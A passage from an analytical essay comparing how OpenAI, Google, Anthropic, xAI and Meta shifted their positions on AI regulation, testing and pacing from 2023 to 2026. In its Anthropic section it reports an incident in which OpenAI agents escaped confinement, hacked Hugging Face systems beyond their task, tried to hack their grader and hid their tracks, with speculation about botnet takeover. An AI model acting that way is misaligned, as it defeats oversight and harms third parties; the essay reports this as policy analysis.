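Meanwhile the US government had begun to interfere with releases. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that in June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. By July Lehane was complaining about "an undefined federal process" as well as a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI said in *Keeping America out in front on AI* that it had pressed for clear criteria on which systems officials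 should review and how quickly.

In 2023 a licence would have restricted a company that was free to release whatever it liked. In the summer of 2026, a fixed procedure with a deadline might have given OpenAI more freedom than it had, so a call for regulation was no longer necessarily a call for tighter limits. This cannot fully explain OpenAI's support for regulation, because the company had endorsed state audits in May, before either intervention.

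### Who may block a release

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to go through CAISI's evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

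That is the lighter form of mandatory testing, close to a disclosure duty and much weaker than the revocable licence of 2023. Under the blueprint, CAISI could not halt releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* project published a markup of the blueprint that identifies this as the sharpest contrast with Anthropic, which wants a federal agency that can block or reverse a deployment. Pielemeier and colleagues write in their comparison that OpenAI does not address whether CAISI should have this power, but they worked from its policy agenda and Lehane's essay.

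OpenAI was more willing to restrict others. The blueprint includes stronger export controls on chips and a ban on unevaluated frontier models in federal computer systems. The export controls would bind foreign developers and place little burden on OpenAI.

In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE reports that he cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models, and thought the forum could guard against unsafe racing between developers. He had discussed the idea with heads of government at a G7 summit in France. Lehane told reporters afterwards that shared standards could help participating countries keep their access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders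 on global standards forum for advanced models*.

This plan is weaker than the nuclear comparison suggests. The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have inspected developers and restricted what they deployed. The forum's main sanction would be to withhold access, which might influence a government that wanted the best American models but would hardly threaten the company that made them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* draws a lesson from finance. International standards on bank capital worked because national regulators enforced them, and countries that ignored the standards on money laundering risked being blacklisted. An AI forum would need comparable enforcement.

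*A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, a Google white paper from June 2026, sets out the company's position on who may block a model's release. It proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), funded by industry and overseen by a government department, with a board of independent directors and company representatives. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would certify for itself that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate testing standards.

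Auditors would check once a year whether the company had kept to its framework. They would see a predefined set of documents, and the company could correct problems before the auditors finished their report. FARO would keep the report confidential. Tests against common standards might become compulsory later. Google's president of global affairs spoke of "voluntary audits", which suggests an even lighter scheme (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*).

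FARO could still grow stronger. Google compares it to bodies that write and enforce binding rules under a government agency's supervision, such as FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. The paper is vague about what would happen to a company whose attestation proved false.

At first FARO would cover developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. That would exempt cheaply trained models such as DeepSeek-V3.2. Google dislikes compute as a measure and wants to replace it promptly with a test of dangerous capabilities. Everything below the frontier would stay mostly under existing law, much as Google had wanted in 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this division lets Google help decide which harms deserve special attention. Google also hoped other governments would automatically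 accept models verified by FARO. In 2025 it had similarly asked that only a company's home government evaluate that company's models in depth.

Three weeks later, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body that would also resemble FINRA but would test the models itself, together with federal agencies. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. This would effectively be a licence for release, although an industry-funded body under federal supervision would have the power to refuse it.

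Hassabis would define frontier models by their benchmark scores and exempt models that score below the threshold. The rule could cover open and closed models from any country, so a model trained with little compute that had nearly caught up might need to pass, whereas FARO's initial compute threshold could miss it. His version is therefore harder on fast followers, and also on Google, which would have to submit its own best models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body running by the end of the year and called his talks with the administration "very positive".

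Altman called the proposal "thoughtful". Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed it. But Microsoft's most detailed plan was still the one from 2023, which Pielemeier and colleagues used in their November 2026 comparison. In their published positions, Microsoft favours a licence from a public regulator, Google favours self-certification that might become a required test, and OpenAI favours mandatory testing with no requirement to pass.

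The praise from rivals worried some critics. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it harder. This again fits prediction 1, and the exemptions limit the effect as they did in 2023. Self-interest explains Google's record fairly well, since the company resisted a new regulator when it trailed and proposed one after it had joined the leaders. But models had also become much more dangerous in the meantime, which might have changed the mind of a company that cared only about safety.

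### Agreement that progress should slow

Testing a finished model does not slow the research that produces the next one. In June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when necessary, so that safety work and society could keep up (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). They expected that within a few years AI systems doing AI research would determine the pace of progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Hassabis's standards body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

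In late July OpenAI backed a petition in which 1,224 AI workers asked for regulation to "pace the frontier". Altman had just described an incident in which one of the company's agents escaped its confinement and hacked another AI company. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reported that he called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found that the industry's leaders were close to agreeing that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no developer could risk slowing down alone.

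In early September, Pachocki called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules, as reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). The same weekend, OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its research.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). The next day he accepted that pacing would have drawbacks but said that maintaining confidence in American developers justified them (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

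None of this committed OpenAI to a legal limit on how fast it develops AI. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. Two days after Altman's reply to Amodei, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of Senate talks that Anthropic and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself.

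On 30 November OpenAI added a different kind of limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improved and people's own abilities grew, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). This cap is tied to human abilities rather than to the best existing model. If it sits above today's frontier, the leaders can keep advancing for now and will reach it first. Their rivals could then catch up, which prediction 3 expects a leader to resist. How much OpenAI would give up depends on where the limit lies and who enforces it.

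## Anthropic: from disclosure rules to a slower frontier

Anthropic trailed OpenAI by five ECI points at the end of 2023 and had caught up by August 2026. By then it was also asking for tighter rules than OpenAI, including giving the government power to block releases. But its demands did not tighten steadily as it caught up. It asked for mandatory tests in 2023, mainly for disclosure by 2025, and for mandatory tests again in 2026.

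### Disclosure first

In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders. He compared AI to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if designed badly. He also warned that the science of testing AI was at an early stage.

That second point became an argument for milder rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic had come to favour disclosure. The company thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might itself act dangerously, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written too early could therefore create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers.

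He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company commits itself to a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, the ones that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the effort, while the list leaves out some of the biggest risks. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

Legislators could start with disclosure rules, then use what developers reported to write narrower and stricter laws. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic asked governments to enforce transparency about developers' safety plans and to help measure the most serious risks. That year it backed disclosure laws in California and New York.

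Amodei's account omits that he had asked Congress for compulsory tests in 2023. He does give a second reason for the milder request, that disclosure had "felt like all that was possible" politically. Anthropic therefore asked for less while its rank was rising. Prediction 1 implies that it should have asked for more, because a small company should fear the cost of mandatory tests and a leader should welcome it.

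### The June 2026 proposal

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had shown that frontier AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei limited this power to the four risks and asked for protection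 against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to secure their model weights and report incidents promptly.

OpenAI's blueprint, published the same month, would have let a developer release a model regardless of the test results. Amodei later described Anthropic as the first large AI company to support tests that could block a release, in a post translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). But Altman and Microsoft had both proposed licences in 2023, so Anthropic was at most the first to return to the idea.

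Like OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023, Anthropic's support for such tests counts against prediction 4. It fits prediction 1 better, because Anthropic could easily afford the tests by then. The Decoder noted that the company had filed a draft for a stock market listing early that month.

Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Amodei wanted democracies to share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. He credited export controls with much of America's lead over China and wanted them tightened. The Decoder called this Cold War logic.

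### Two reasons to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei still thought slowing AI was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*). On 12 September, he called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind.

The first was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that it was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that, unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

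His other reason was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the hack that Altman had described in July. Hugging Face runs a popular website for sharing open-weight models. In Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The swarm also tried to hack the "grader" scoring its performance. Puel adds that the agents hid their tracks.

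Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm with the same motives and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The timing is his own guess. He acknowledged that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and argued that every frontier developer should act as if this incident had happened to it.

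Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

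This argument holds better for research than for politics. Legislators and inspectors could have used more time in 2023 even if researchers could not, and Amodei had complained in June that policy moves far more slowly than AI. His view of the 2023 pause counts against prediction 3, though only in hindsight. Anthropic had not yet matched GPT-4, so it stood to gain from a cap at that level.

His two reasons make the case for slowing down more urgent, but they do not resolve his objection from January, because they do not make autocracies any more likely to join a slowdown.

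### The three stages

Amodei tried to deal with that problem by starting with steps that did not depend on rivals. Under pacing, as he defines it, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

In the first stage, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors already work inside large banks. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. This stage comes first because without it nobody could verify a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it on its own and asked governments to require it of the other developers.

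In the second stage, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination would be legally difficult for competitors, so the companies would need government support.

In the third stage, the United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei (2026) restated the plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describing this stage as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

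For the United States, the chip controls make slowing down safer. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up almost three times as fast. The controls also give China reason to suspect that the plan is meant to keep it behind.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could happen without developers losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. An equal slowdown preserves the gaps between competitors, which makes it an unusually easy restraint for the leader to accept. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous, but he did not want the industry to police itself.

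Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is to set an example that competitors feel pressure to follow, for instance because job candidates prefer the more careful company. In November he wrote that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead, but conceded that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade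 a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could have suspended one.

Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, so developers could choose the least demanding one. The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluator, and it would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public.

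Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had welcomed OpenAI's support for outside audits in Illinois, said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law. Hashim did think parts of the draft, including the rules on company security and automated AI research, were better than the FRONTIER Act.

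In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a long reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft only translated the June proposal into legal language and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said the damage thresholds came from California law. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but he thought a power to halt models needed safeguards against abuse. He promised to revise the preemption wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

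Mowshowitz replied that officials must be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. An evaluator chosen by the developer might also be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

Hashim and Mowshowitz both concluded that Anthropic was protecting its business. The company had recent reason to fear officials, since the Commerce Department's order in June had forced it to withdraw two models. But the draft might not have prevented another such order, because the June order restricted foreign access, and Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

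In December Amodei accepted responsibility for the mistakes, according to the translation in 凤凰网. He said Anthropic should not have presented the text as something like a complete bill, and that it went too far in overriding state laws. He had not read it because he did not see it as a serious attempt to pass a law.

Amodei also answered the charge of self-interest. He argued that an agency that must convince a court can be stricter in practice than one that can block models at will, because it has to be rigorous. An agency that doesn't have to justify its decisions, he said, may become careless and approve too much. He admitted that Anthropic had biases. But while working on a California bill in 2024, he had read public choice theory, the branch of economics that includes Stigler's work on regulation, and concluded that critics' talk of regulatory capture in AI made almost no sense.

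His argument about courts supports judicial review in general, but it does not explain why a court should weigh only the harms of blocking a model, or why evaluators should need no licence. Carelessness may explain those flaws just as well as self-interest, but congressional offices still received a weaker proposal than the one Amodei was defending in public. By December he was unsure whether Anthropic would draft any new legislation. Instead, it would judge other people's bills by the principles he had published the week before.

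### Five principles for legislation

Amodei published the second pacing essay on 30 November. He again rejected a pause, as both infeasible and undesirable, and proposed five elements for AI laws:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
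3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to grant the access that Anthropic had already promised.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
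5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

These principles go well beyond the October draft. Evaluators outside government would need a licence, and officials could stop a model before its training was finished. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train. He contrasts them with the limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed the same day, which specified no government role or means of enforcement.

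The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei wanted to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. He did not want to ban the work AI already does to improve AI, such as writing code to filter training data. Under his proposal, a developer could still sell a new model during the wait, so the rule would slow its research rather than reduce its revenue. The rule would mainly bind the leaders, because a trailing developer's new model might not be capable enough to trigger it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself.

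The fifth principle could have the opposite effect. In September Amodei had also considered capping the compute that developers spend on capabilities research, but according to Parekh he came to prefer capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. The leader would reach each threshold first, just as it would reach a cap first, but a company with a large safety staff might also satisfy the agency sooner than its rivals.

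### Whether the United States has enough time

A 60-day wait for each generation of models would add less than 60 days per generation, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations separate today's AI from the dangerous kind. Six waits would then add almost a year if research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, account for the continued research and find that superintelligence would arrive about four months later.

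They used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's own estimates are similar. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Both analyses rely on the same model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Still, both delays are well short of the year or two Amodei hoped to gain, unless the agency lengthened the wait or the fifth principle added much more delay.

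Lifland supports both the waiting period and giving the government power to block training. His main objection is that a slowdown confined to the United States cannot last long enough. He expects it to take many years to learn, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He reads Amodei as believing that the United States could make the risk very small mostly on its own, though Amodei does not say so outright.

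Even Amodei's more modest target is hard to reach alone. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from four to nine months, and in Gan's scenario even a complete halt gives the leader only 12 months before its rival catches up. Tighter chip controls might extend the lead.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause unworkable and says Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Much of their disagreement is about how long the safety research will take. If it takes a year or two, tighter chip controls and a domestic slowdown might provide enough time, but if it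 takes many years, the United States needs China's agreement.

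## Elon Musk and xAI: a later entrant that backed a pause

Amodei believes developers would have learned little from a pause in 2023. Elon Musk called for one that March, while he was setting up xAI to compete with OpenAI. xAI has trailed the leader for most of its existence, and Musk has supported limits on AI for longer than any other head of a large developer. His record is therefore a good test of whether trailing developers support restraint in order to catch up.

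### The letter of March 2023

Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The signatories wanted all developers to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If developers did not agree to it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a binding moratorium instead.

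During the halt, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would enforce. Developers could keep improving their existing models. Governments would set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make developers liable for harm.

The letter quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might "at some point" need to limit the growth of the compute they used. The signatories said that point had arrived. But they did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and a developer would need a definition before it began training. Fortune (2023) noted that they also did not explain how anyone would verify the halt.

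More than 1,100 people signed the letter within days, and the total later passed 30,000. The Decoder reported that early signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI company. Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed. Bengio and Russell had no rival to GPT-4 to sell, so a wish to catch up might explain some of the signatures but cannot explain the whole letter.

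The letter did not bring about a pause. Six months later, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom".

Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter. The press discovered the company in April, and he announced it on 12 July. Critics concluded that he had signed to buy time. This fits prediction 3, because a cap at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI while leaving xAI free to hire researchers, buy chips and train models up to that level.

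The benefit to xAI would have been limited, however. A six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, before xAI released its first model, Grok, in November. OpenAI would have lost six months at most, unless governments extended the halt, and xAI would then have faced the same safety protocols as everyone else. Even so, Musk was asking competitors to stop work that his own company could not yet do.

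### Earlier warnings and the California bill

Musk warned about AI long before he founded xAI. In October 2014, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI probably the biggest existential threat to humanity and suggested national or international oversight. The following January, he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research. In July 2017, he told American state governors that they should regulate AI before it caused a disaster. At the time, he was on the board of OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015, so the rules he wanted could have restricted his own project.

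He repeated the request at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, the same week that xAI released Grok. He said that regulation would be "annoying" but that experience had shown it was good to have a referee (Seal (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*).

On 26 August 2024 Musk endorsed SB 1047, the California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models. He called it a tough decision that would upset some people, but said California should "probably" pass the bill. He said he had advocated regulating AI for more than 20 years, just as governments regulate other products that might endanger the public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

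The endorsement is harder than the letter to explain as a way of catching up, because the bill gave Musk no obvious advantage over his competitors. xAI would have had to obey it too, since Grok 3 exceeded the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations six months after the endorsement. Under prediction 4, xAI should therefore have resisted the bill. Prediction 1, about fixed costs, matters less because xAI had raised $6 billion in May 2024 and could afford to comply.

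Musk may also have backed the bill out of hostility to OpenAI. On 5 August he filed a new lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, and Musk endorsed it five days later. By then, backing the bill also meant publicly opposing his main rival, though the timing does not prove that this was his motive.

### How xAI behaved

When he launched xAI in July 2023, Musk said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but since a pause did not seem realistic, he would try to build a safe version himself. Anthropic has made a similar case for competing at the frontier. This argument can justify building AI quickly despite fearing it, but only if the company building it is more careful than the competitors it hopes to beat.

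xAI said it built its first large data centre, Colossus in Memphis, in just 122 days. Two years after xAI's launch, Grok 4 briefly brought the company almost level with the leader. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and reported in its stock market filing that its capital spending on AI in 2025 was $12.7 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *xAI 正式更名为 SpaceXAI，全新 logo 同步上路*. That was more than three times what it spent on rockets and satellite internet.

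The company was slower with its safety work. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework for managing severe risks and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published the report in August.

One of the framework's tests for loss of control required a model to lie less than half the time on a public honesty benchmark. Grok 4 passed with a rate of 43%. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Musk had signed, gave xAI a D for safety and Anthropic the highest grade, a C+.

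xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that compliance would reveal trade secrets. These disputes were mainly about copyright and disclosure, so they don't contradict Musk's support for SB 1047, which was aimed at preventing catastrophes. xAI's weak safety framework is a more serious departure from what he had said, because it dealt with the dangers he had warned about.

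Musk sounded more resigned once xAI was competitive. In July 2025 he said he would want to be around to see advanced AI even if it turned out badly for humanity (Hetzner, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, 2025). That December he said he would like to slow down AI and robotics but that it was impossible (Barchart, *Elon Musk Warns He Wants to ‘Slow Down AI and Robotics’*, 2025). xAI was then about eight points behind OpenAI, so prediction 3 implies he should have been asking for a cap. A month later Amodei, whose company was closer to the lead, gave much the same reason for not slowing down.

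### Review by competitors

By July 2026 Musk no longer wanted the government to lead oversight of AI. He proposed that leading developers immediately start giving one another a week or two of access to new models before release and holding a call every few weeks about safety and security. The government would step in only if one company reported a problem that another was failing to fix. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model should be released (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

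Competitors understand frontier models better than most officials do, and they have a strong incentive to look for faults. But they might also exaggerate a fault to delay a rival's product, or overlook one in the hope of getting the same treatment. A trailing company, as xAI was that summer, could learn more from a fortnight with the leader's model than the leader could learn from the trailing company's model. The 2023 letter had also said that decisions about advanced AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", but this plan would leave nearly all of those decisions to them.

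Companies could have begun some of this cooperation without a new system. As Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon already exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though they do not share unreleased models. xAI was not a member of the forum.

On 12 September Musk responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown with "Dario is right" (Brewster 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Unlike Amodei and Altman, he did not promise to let in outside evaluators.

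Nine days later, Musk's company released Grok 4.7 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The release did not break the principle he had just endorsed, since Amodei was not asking for a pause. In November, Musk mocked Anthropic, suggesting that it might create the superintelligence it feared (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*).

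By then xAI was no longer an independent company. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June and renamed the business SpaceXAI in July. On 4 October Musk changed the name again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Frank, 2026, *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI*).

SpaceX also earns money from its rivals' progress by selling them computing capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month and Google $920 million, which would total about $26 billion a year, or twice what SpaceX invested in AI in 2025. Anthropic's filings show agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). In November Musk reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026)).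 The same month, American regulators authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as AI data centres (MadRobot's *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites* (2026)).

These contracts complicate Musk's interests. SpaceX trails other developers, so it could gain from a cap on frontier AI, but it also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google and could lose if the cap meant they needed less.

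### Strategy, conviction or rivalry

Musk warned about AI in 2014, when he had no AI company, and again in 2017, when he was still helping to run OpenAI. Those warnings therefore cannot be explained by a plan to help xAI catch up or by a feud with OpenAI, and he probably believes that AI is dangerous. It is unclear how far that belief has determined which limits he supports and how he runs his own company.

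The explanation that Musk backed limits to help xAI catch up best fits the 2023 letter, which would have held OpenAI back while barely affecting xAI. It fits SB 1047 poorly because the bill would have applied to both companies, and it doesn't explain why Musk did not press for another cap in December 2025 or July 2026, when xAI was again well behind. His preference for a smaller government role in 2026 might reflect a change in his politics as easily as a change in xAI's rank.

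Both the letter and the endorsement are consistent with Musk's rivalry with OpenAI, which he has pursued through a takeover bid and lawsuits. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, but OpenAI rejected the offer. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit over the company's move away from its non-profit form (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The next month a judge dismissed a separate suit by xAI, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take trade secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

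The non-profit lawsuit could also have come from conviction, since someone worried about AI might want a charity to control it. The trade-secrets suit was an ordinary commercial dispute. But rivalry does not explain why Musk backed a slowdown that Altman had just endorsed, or why he proposed calls with Altman about safety in July, saying they could set aside their differences "for the good of the world".

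Conviction explains more of what Musk has said than either alternative, but it does not explain xAI's actions well. A founder who put safety first could have published Grok 4's safety report on time, set a stricter test for dishonesty and joined the Frontier Model Forum without government permission. None of these steps would have required xAI to stop training or depended on what OpenAI did.

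## Meta and other open-weight or trailing developers: the case against binding rules

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has resisted limits on AI whatever his company's rank, whereas Musk supported them before he had an AI company of his own. Meta nearly matched the leader in July 2024, was far behind by the end of 2025 and had partly recovered by August 2026, but it did not support a slowdown or licences for frontier models at any of those points. Many other companies also object to requiring licences for models, mostly because they publish weights or depend on others who do.

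### Who opposes licensing

Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 and let most companies use them for free. That autumn Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, accused the companies that were asking for regulation of seeking regulatory capture in the name of safety.

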